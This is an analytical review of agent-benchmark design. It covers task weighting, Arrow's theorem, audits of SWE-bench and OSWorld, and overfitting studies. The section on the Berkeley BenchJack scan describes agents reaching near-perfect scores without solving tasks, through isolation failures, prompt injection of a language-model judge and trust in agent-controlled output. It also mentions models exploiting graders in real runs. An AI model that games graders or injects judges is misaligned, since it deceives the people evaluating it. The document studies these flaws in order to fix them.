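An average also requires a decision about how much each domain counts. Suppose that G is a general agent and S specializes in the first of three domains:

| Agent | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, domain 1 counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| S | 90 | 50 | 30 | 56.7 | 65 |

S leads whenever domain 1 gets more than 40% of the weight and domains 2 and 3 split the rest equally. Both rankings are valid, because a firm that does most of its work in domain 1 should prefer S, while one with varied work should prefer G. The choice of weights especially affects comparisons between a general and a specialized agent, since G averages 60 under any weights and S can average anything from 30 to 90.

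Organizers give each domain a weight, even if they never discuss it. A domain they leave out has a weight of zero, and if they average over all tasks, a domain with more tasks counts more. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes ranking by the mean as following "unspoken utilitarian principles" and offers a set of voting rules as alternatives.

A point in one domain may not be worth as much as a point in another. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who argued in 2012 that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Averaging the two percentages gives a point of accuracy on irises the same weight as a point on mushrooms.

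### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, study these choices with the theory of elections, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking of the models. To the second kind, Zhang and Hardt apply a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following:

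- put A above B whenever A ranks above B on every task
- prevent any single task from dictating the result
- leave A and B in the same order when other models enter, as long as their order on each task stays the same
- work for every possible combination of rankings

Benchmarks of this kind usually rank models by how often they beat other models, and this rule breaks the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, nine tasks rank models A, B and C, and then a fourth model, D, enters:

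| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after D enters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. After D enters, B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has 9. (The paper prints 17 for A, which appears to be an error and doesn't affect the order.) Although A and B haven't changed, B takes the lead because it beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six.

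Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured the stability of seven of these. They imagined replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, so a task with half its labels randomized counts half as much in the average. They searched over such replacements, in effect over task weights, and used the largest change in ranking they found as their measure of sensitivity.

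They compared this with diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are effectively random. Across the averaging benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that the search could reverse was 0.96. It was 0.77 when they instead used the furthest move by any single model. For eleven ranking-based benchmarks, where the disturbance was adding weaker models, the two correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

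SuperGLUE, which has eight fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search could reverse 12% of its model pairs. OpenLLM, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54%.

Part of the trade-off follows from the definitions, because no weighting can change the order of the models if every task ranks them in the same order. The search also finds a worst case, in which some tasks can count a hundredth as much as others, and no organizer would choose such weights. The milder version of the experiment is more worrying, because even with no task counting less than half as much as any other, the search could move one model on OpenLLM by 45% of the ranking's length.

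If different agents do best on different tasks, the best agent depends on what the user needs. A benchmark of near-duplicate tasks would not show this, so organizers should not choose similar tasks just to make the score easier to interpret.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply that the theorem applies only to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and that real scores are more orderly. They show that majority comparisons give a consistent ranking if, for example, the models fit on a line where each voter has one favourite point and prefers models less the further they are from it. They tested this on HELM's results for exam questions in 57 subjects, using measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the voters.

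For 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%), the condition held in all 57 subjects. When models were ranked by average position instead, adding some extra model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the subjects. So a stable ranking is sometimes possible, but organizers have to check. The result also concerns disagreement between measures, and disagreement between tasks from different domains may be less orderly.

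The way votes combine also matters to developers who cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a test dataset as a way to change that task's vote, with the effort required varying by task. A developer who wants first place would then look for the set of votes they could change with the least total effort to secure it.

### A taxonomy in place of a population

In *OmniaBench*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing list of domains. They used app stores, product documents and industry classifications to build a taxonomy of 90 broad domains and 354 narrower ones, covering consumers, businesses and employees. A language model then helped generate environments and tasks, which people checked and refined. The leaderboard version has 644 tasks, including one multi-turn task for each narrower domain.

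With so many domains, the choice of domains adds little error to the average, but the tasks are still not a random sample. In each narrower domain, the team kept the multi-turn task with the longest chain of tool calls, so the score reflects performance on the most elaborate tasks the generator produced and may be a poor guide to performance on typical ones. The tasks also share a generator and a tool format. This may favour agents built around that format, and a shortcut based on either could work in all 354 domains.

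Scores for single domains are much weaker evidence. Shen and colleagues report that rankings shift between the 90 broad domains. But each domain has only about seven tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 19 points, and luck alone could produce many of these shifts.

The benchmark also shows how much depends on weights. Its overall score is the share of the 644 tasks that a model passes. The percentages for the three groups of users imply 323 business tasks, 215 consumer tasks and 106 employee tasks, so business work counts three times as much as employee work. The tasks also come from four construction methods, which produced between 30 and 354 tasks each. Counting the user groups equally, or the four methods equally, changes the scores of the top four models as follows:

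| Model | Published score | User groups count equally | Construction methods count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.5 | 56.4 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 54.4 |

GLM-5.2, an open-source model, is third in the published ranking. It would be first if the user groups were weighted equally, and seventh if the construction methods were. The second change lowers its rank because it passed only 27% of the 60 scheduling, allocation and other optimization tasks, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard error of each published score is about two points, so the order of these four models was uncertain even before any reweighting.

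### One factor behind many scores

Weights would matter less if most tasks depended on the same ability, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks. They applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of benchmarks that account for the differences in scores. A single component explained most of the variation.

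They also found a lot of repetition. After they selected 12 benchmarks, the ranking on each remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking on one of the 12. Within a benchmark, three representative tasks usually gave nearly the same ranking as the full set, with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.75 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with more varied tasks.

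This is a substantial reply to the argument from sampling. An agent that leads on a dozen varied benchmarks will probably do well on the next one, even though nobody drew the dozen at random. Comparisons between agents are also more precise than the 6.3-point error suggests, because a hard domain lowers everyone's score. Shi and colleagues attribute 75% of the variance in scores to differences between benchmarks. If two agents' scores have a correlation of 0.75 across domains, and each varies by 20 points, the standard error of the gap between them over ten domains is

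20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.75)) / √10 ≈ 4.5 points

Without any correlation it would be 8.9 points. Still, a general agent would need to lead by about nine points, or two standard errors, for an evaluator to be fairly confident that the lead extends beyond those ten domains.

The same 75% also limits what the common factor can predict. The factor helps predict which of two agents will do better in a new domain, but not whether the better one will pass 20% or 80% of the tasks, since that depends mainly on the domain.

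Part of the factor's strength probably comes from the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Almost any test will rank a very small model below a very large one. Models of similar ability are harder to rank, as the top of the OmniaBench table suggests.

The evidence is weakest for comparisons between general and specialized agents. Scores on benchmarks of specialized capabilities, such as FinanceAgent and LabBench, were hard to predict from scores on the other benchmarks, and these are areas where a developer might well build a specialized agent. Shi and colleagues also used the same four scaffolds throughout, none written for a particular domain. An agent like S, with 90% in one domain and 30% in another, would be an exception to the pattern, and their data don't show how common such exceptions are.

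### Abilities instead of tasks

About a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people. Their results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that AI researchers should learn from how psychologists test people, but warns against interpreting machines' scores the same way as people's.

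A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn the game, but a chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two agents with the same prior knowledge both reach 80% on an unfamiliar kind of task, one after ten examples and the other after ten thousand, they get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

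Chollet asks for "developer-aware generalization", meaning success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Adding more tasks to a public benchmark does little to test this, because developers still know the tasks in advance and can prepare the system for them. Chollet's own benchmark, ARC, consists of abstract puzzles that require only basic knowledge that people are thought to have from birth or early childhood.

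He draws on José Hernández-Orallo, whose 2017 survey considered evaluation by ability instead of by task. An ability, in this sense, can't be observed directly, so researchers use a statistical model to infer it from results on a varied set of tasks. They then use it to predict performance on tasks outside the set. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed extending the methods of human testing to animals and AI agents. If this worked, evaluators wouldn't need a list of every task, but in 2017 Hernández-Orallo considered such methods to be at a very early stage.

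Tests designed for people don't transfer easily to programs, because a program's developer may have seen the questions. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the developer of such a program solves the problem in the abstract, and the program merely carries out the solution.

Labelling tasks by capability isn't enough either. Shen and colleagues assign OmniaBench tasks to ten capabilities, including planning and tool use, and score each capability by averaging the scores of all tasks with that label. If an agent plans well but calls the wrong tool on a task with both labels, the failure can lower its planning score as well as its tool-use score.

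Chollet's proposal has its own problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence. Answering this objection would require showing that agents that learn the puzzles quickly also learn other work quickly, and choosing the other work raises the problem of the missing population again. Efficiency is also hard to calculate for a language model because the calculation must account for what was in the model's training data.

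*Position: Agentic Systems Should be General* (2026) nevertheless argues for broader tests, on the grounds that narrow benchmarks hold back the development of agents. It recommends that evaluation prioritize how well an agent adapts to new environments, from command lines and websites to biological and physical settings. This is partly compatible with what Raji and colleagues recommend, despite the apparent conflict. They object to claims about ability in the abstract, whereas "this agent can do useful work within an hour in software it has never seen" is a specific claim that someone could test. The test would need new environments each time, and if scores vary by 20 points between environments, using ten per round would still leave an error of about six points in the average.

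## Surveys and audits of how agent benchmarks are built

An agent can face a new environment in a test only if somebody has held that environment back. In mid-2024, Kapoor and colleagues checked 17 agent benchmarks against their rule that a more general agent needs a less familiar holdout:

| Intended generality | Benchmarks | With a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | 1 | 1 |
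| Task-specific | 6 | 3 |
| Domain-general | 8 | 1 |
| General-purpose | 2 | 0 |

Four of the seven narrower benchmarks had a suitable holdout, compared with one of the ten broader ones. With so few benchmarks, the difference could be due to chance. Randomly assigning five holdouts among the 17 benchmarks would put four or more in the narrower group about 6% of the time.

The rule is also harder to meet for broad benchmarks, because holding back a domain means building a whole environment that no agent developer may practise on, which is more work than holding back some maths problems. So the counts suggest that general agents had less protection against overfitting, but not that the designers of broad benchmarks were more careless.

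Kapoor and colleagues counted a holdout even if the designers had only said they intended to make one, so fewer than five benchmarks may have had a suitable holdout. Seven had neither a holdout nor a plan for one. The remaining five had or planned one that did not fit the benchmark's level of generality.

When a paper didn't make its intended level of generality clear, Kapoor and colleagues guessed, and a different guess could change the verdict. They drew the 17 benchmarks from earlier collections, a workshop and benchmarks they already knew, so the sample is not random. Many benchmarks now widely used are newer than the survey, and later reviews have focused on definitions, tasks and graders rather than holdouts.

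### STeP on WebArena

WebArena lacks the holdout it needs, whether it is treated as a task-specific or a domain-general benchmark. If it is task-specific, it should include websites that have changed since developers last saw them, but its six sites never change. If it is domain-general, it should include tasks on unfamiliar sites, and it has none.

This is why STeP, with its hand-written policies, could score 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent may call such policies dozens of times in one task, so small risks of failure add up. If a redesign of the website gave each call a 2% chance of failing, a task that needed 30 calls would fail 45% of the time. Judging from the agent's design rather than from a test, they expect STeP's accuracy to be drastically lower on completely new websites, because none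 of its policies would apply.

STeP's developers were aiming only at a fixed list of tasks, so its score became misleading when it appeared on a leaderboard that a company might use to choose a web agent. Kapoor and colleagues therefore hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts. They argue that designing one benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than inspecting every agent tested on it.

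They also found ordinary mistakes in the evaluation that a holdout would not have fixed. STeP's developers left out eight of the 812 tasks and marked some failed tasks as successes. WebArena's clone of Reddit also limits how often a user can post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another is more likely to fail them.

### Definitions and samples

A benchmark with a perfect holdout can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked 445 language model benchmarks for this problem. They used keywords and a language model to filter 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, then had 29 experts read the remaining papers and answer a fixed set of questions about each.

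Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Of the benchmarks, 61.2% measured a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues give the example of "agentic capabilities", which one benchmark divides into recognizing user intent, alignment and producing structured output. They recommend measuring such components separately. Otherwise, two agents can get the same total score for different reasons. This is especially likely with general agents because the claims about them cover so many abilities.

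Bean and colleagues also found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on samples of convenience, meaning tasks from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27.0% relied on them in part. Only 7.0% relied wholly on random sampling from a defined set of tasks, which the usual error margins assume. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses the exam has the same numbers, so its scores would not predict how well a model performs on problems with larger ones. Hiding half the questions would not reveal the problem, because the hidden half would have easy numbers too.

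These percentages are imprecise. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review is good evidence about research habits but weaker evidence about agent benchmarks, because it covers language-model benchmarks in general. Many of these are sets of exam-style questions, and fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks.

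### Tasks and graders that give the wrong result

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and added a third part on how developers report results. They applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, which they chose for popularity and to cover the main kinds of agent work. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in reporting, and for eight, the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

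Failing an item on a checklist does not reveal how much the scores are wrong, so the team ran experiments to measure the effect of some flaws. Besides the empty-response problem in τ-bench, they reported these:

| Benchmark | Work it tests | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Software features | The agent has access to the tests that grade it | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
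| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | The test inputs vary too little | Overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Web tasks | Loose text matching and a language-model judge that nobody had validated | Overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer tasks | Live websites changed after release | Understated one agent's score in the Chrome section by 28 points |

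The errors range in size from negligible to total, so the count of seven flawed benchmarks out of ten is not very informative. Unlike the other errors, OSWorld's makes agents score too low. Of its 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, 13 had stopped working because their graders looked for page elements that the websites had since changed, so an agent could do those tasks correctly and still fail.

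A checklist can also help before a benchmark is released. Zhu and colleagues used theirs to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 points. One of the benchmark's graders had counted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack worked.

OpenAI found many more errors like those in OSWorld in software tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the same set.

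This time OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They judged 59.4% to be seriously flawed:

- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of implementation, such as a function name that the problem description never mentions
- 18.8% had tests for extra features that the description did not ask for
- 5.1% had other faults

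The 59.4% figure represents 82 of the 138 problems OpenAI re-examined. These were the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 make up 16.4% of all 500 problems, which is a lower bound on the faulty share because OpenAI did not re-examine the rest. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining failures gave very little evidence of what models could not do.

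Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning referred to release notes that included it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks.

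Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse in this benchmark. When a test requires an unstated function name, a capable programmer who has never seen the project may fail, while a model that has memorized the published fix can pass. Memorization therefore distorts scores most on problems with such tests. OpenAI has an interest in how people read these scores, but it reported contamination in its own models as well as its competitors'.

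OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the audit would have missed any faults in them.

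Models can pass some broken tasks. The top score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some of these passes probably came from tests that were too lenient, which the agent review found in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. At least 26 must have another explanation, such as a lucky guess at an unstated requirement or a memory of the original code. Simply adding or subtracting 30 points would therefore be the wrong way to correct the score.

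The two software audits also suggest why broad benchmarks may be harder to repair. OpenAI's engineers carried out at least 828 reviews for the first audit and 1,430 for the second, and these reviews needed only software engineers. Reviewing a benchmark like OmniaBench as closely would require people who know the work in each of its 354 narrow domains. The difficulty also depends on the tasks, because short factual answers take less effort to review than code.

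### A scan for ways to score without doing the tasks

Reviewers who look for faulty tasks may not notice that an agent could bypass the tasks. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of a search for such exploits in eight agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent, without solving any tasks, scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld.

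The team then scanned ten benchmarks, as described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages: working out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, searching for flaws, and building and testing an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official starting point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run, which rules out editing the scores afterwards.

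BenchJack found 219 flaws and produced near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

| Class | What is wrong with the design |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs or interprets material from the agent as code |
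| Prompt injection of a judge | Text from the agent can influence a language model that marks it |
| Weak string matching | The grader gives credit for particular words |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The scoring rule checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require |

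Some flaws can't be exploited by themselves. Open internet access does no harm if nothing useful is online, though it may matter in combination with another flaw. Flaws in six of the eight classes led directly to the high scores. The two most common causes were isolation failure and trusting untrusted output, which can both be exploited without reasoning about individual tasks.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Counting flaws is a poor way to compare benchmarks, because many task-specific errors may hardly change the total score, while one flaw in the setup that all tasks share can determine it completely. For example, OpenAI's reviewers could have corrected every faulty test in SWE-bench Verified and still left it open to the exploit that BenchJack found.

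### GAIA and the case for breadth

*Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) classes GAIA as a test of general ability because its questions require reasoning, web browsing, tool use and handling several media. The exploit agent did about as well on GAIA as on benchmarks that test only coding, which suggests that covering many kinds of work does not protect a benchmark from being exploited.

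GAIA grades its varied questions in the same way. Zhu and colleagues list the method as answer matching, in which a program compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. An exploit could hardly score 98% unless it relied on something that nearly all the questions share, and adding more domains would not remove that weakness.

The result shows that covering a broad range of subjects is not enough to prevent gaming. It does not test the weaker claim that variety reduces the effect of tricks that work on only one family of tasks. For example, STeP's policy for Reddit profiles would be useless on most of GAIA. The scan was designed to find whatever earned the most points, so it did not search for tricks of this kind.

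AgentBench provides some evidence that variety among tasks also helps limit exploits. It was the only benchmark in the larger scan on which the exploit affected fewer than 90% of tasks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the differences between its tasks. The exploit passed every task in a section on databases but did not work in all the other sections. If sections differ in how agents interact and how tasks are graded, an attacker may need a separate exploit for each.

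One benchmark is weak evidence for that idea. A low exploit score can also mean only that the attacker has not yet found the right flaw. The exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld in April, which made the benchmark look relatively safe, but in the scan published the following month OSWorld was among the nine benchmarks with near-perfect exploit scores. The score on AgentBench might rise just as quickly. Because nearly every benchmark failed, whether narrow or broad, the scans can't establish which kind is easier to exploit.

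### From a possible exploit to a published score

A working exploit proves that a high score is possible without the ability being tested, but not that any agent on a leaderboard got its score that way. Some models have exploited graders in real runs, but BenchJack could study the benchmark's code in advance and refine its exploit over several attempts, which an agent normally cannot do. Its results show the worst case, and ordinary scores may be inflated far less.

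In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models only the task description and had them try to pass without solving the task. Across five benchmarks of command-line tasks, the models succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. The benchmarks and methods differ from Berkeley's, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the gap between 16% and Berkeley's near-perfect scores suggests that what an attacker knows about the grader makes a large difference. Because these models were trying to cheat, the 16% rate is weak evidence of how often they would cheat when asked to complete the task.

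To check whether published results are wrong, someone has to regrade the work that agents submitted, which has been done in a few cases. Zhu and colleagues' figure for KernelBench comes from re-examining programs that another team had reported as correct. They also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix. According to Zhu and colleagues, incomplete tests put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong position. This could happen without any agent cheating, because the tests failed to catch some wrong fixes.

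## Experiments that replace familiar tests with fresh ones

Regrading old submissions can reveal grading errors, but it can't show how the same agents would do on tasks their developers had never seen. To find that out, researchers build a new test the same way the old one was built, then run the same agents on both. Interpreting the difference between the two scores is harder than calculating it.

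### What a lower score can mean

Suppose three agents take an old test and then a new one. The table gives two possible outcomes:

| Agent | Old test | New test, first outcome | New test, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 61 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 64 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 55 |

The agents lose ten points on average in both outcomes. In the first, each loses ten and the order stays the same, so the new test is probably just harder. In the second, A loses 19 points while B loses six and C loses five. A harder test alone would not normally cause such uneven losses, so A's developers may have tuned it to the old test.

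Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy, the formula is

old score − new score = (old score − P) + (P − Q) + (Q − new score)

The drop in a system's score from the old test to the new one is the sum of three parts. The first is the old score minus P, the system's true score on the pool of tasks behind the old test. This part contains any overfitting, along with luck on the old test. The second is P minus Q, where Q is the system's true score on the pool behind the new test. This part is the difference in difficulty between the two pools. The third is Q minus the new score, which is luck on the new test. A larger new test shrinks the third part, but adding tasks doesn't remove the second.

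A changed ranking doesn't prove overfitting either, especially if the new test is small. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a benchmark for search systems with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones, so sampling error is about eleven times larger on the private set. When the researchers resampled the private queries, the top system on the public leaderboard came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric, a drop small enough that chance could easily explain it.

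### Ten years of reuse in image recognition

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 has ten categories of small pictures, and the ImageNet test has a thousand categories of photographs. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took images from the original sources, using Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period for ImageNet, and repeated the labelling. Two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original CIFAR-10, and paid online workers chose the ImageNet pictures.

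Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Test | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, a method older than deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

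With 10,000 images, luck could explain only a point or two. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had gone through the most rounds of tuning on the same test. Instead, the better models generally lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the results lie close to a line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that leads another by five points on the old test therefore leads it by about 8.5 on the new one.

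Percentages make this look more favourable to the top models than it is, because a model at 98% has little room to differ from its rivals. A fairer comparison converts each accuracy to a position on the normal curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Recht and colleagues also use this scale. All seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table, with starting accuracies from 86% to 98%, lose between 0.42 and 0.48 on it, so the new test was harder by nearly the same amount for each. On ImageNet the loss rises slightly, from about 0.32 for the weakest models to 0.36 for the strongest. A little overfitting would produce that pattern, but so would a new test whose images vary more in difficulty.

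A further experiment showed how easily the difficulty of a test can change. The ImageNet workers had looked at grids of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues used the share of workers who picked each picture to assemble three test sets from the same pool:

| How the team chose pictures | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change from the old accuracy |
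|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers picked each one | 85% | −3.2 |
| The most often picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 |

The labels were correct in all three sets, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points. How often workers picked the pictures doesn't fully explain the original drop, though. They picked pictures in the old test 71% of the time, slightly less often than those in the matched set, so the matched set should have been a little easier. Something else made the new pictures hard for the models, and Recht and colleagues could not identify it.

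They also acknowledge that years of tuning might have raised every model's old score by about the same amount. The models' ranking would then stay the same, and the drop in scores would look like the result of a harder test. Ruling this out would require a second test drawn at random from exactly the same pool as the first.

### Hidden halves of the same test

In Kaggle's competitions, contestants usually submit answers for one large set of examples, which Kaggle has randomly divided into a public and a private part. They see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

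Thirty-four of these competitions used plain accuracy. In 29 of them, the average gap between public and private scores was within about two points, and either score was equally likely to be higher. Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst. In one insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, the public score was about one point too high. In a speech recognition competition of nearly the same size, the private score was higher. Many of the gaps, especially among the leaders, were larger than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was small.

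The five remaining competitions had larger gaps and unusual test sets. One did not split its data randomly, another had only 90 public examples, and two had only 100 and 209 private examples. The fifth had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people, so the test was much smaller than it looked. Roelofs and colleagues did not count any of the five as clear overfitting, because small tests also make scores noisy. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

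Deliberate tuning can still affect the top ranks of a close contest. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on Higgs boson data with nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which AI agents enter past Kaggle competitions, compares agents with the private leaderboards for this reason.

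The image and Kaggle results are the best evidence that people can reuse a test for years without ruining it. This may be because good strategies are simple, as Bertran and colleagues propose. Agent benchmarks may not withstand reuse as well, because they typically have far fewer than the suggested 10,000 tasks and are often public, whereas Kaggle hides the answers.

### New arithmetic problems

Contamination is another way language models can overfit. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was an obvious benchmark to check for it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, which they commissioned from people who wrote them without help from a language model. The team started with 2,108 problems and discarded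 those on which a second person reached a different answer, those that failed a quality audit, and finally some whose answers were larger than is typical of GSM8K.

Most of their other checks concerned the possibility that the new problems were harder:

- Nineteen people tried to find the one new problem among four old ones, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.
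- Two language models whose training predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The timed test included only about 60 solved problems from each benchmark, too few to detect a slight difference in difficulty. A stronger argument is that among models with similar scores on the old test, some scored much lower on GSM1k and others did not, though extra difficulty should have affected them all alike.

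The largest drops were about eight points. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model, at all sizes, did worse on the new problems. Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 1,205 problems is 1.2 points, so a single two-point drop could easily be chance, but a pattern of drops across a whole family is unlikely to be. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also dropped sharply, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as gaming.

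Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship (a squared rank correlation of 0.36) leaves most of the variation unexplained. Overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but solved more than half of them. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap. Mistral probably didn't clean the training data of that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

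### Practice on the kind of question

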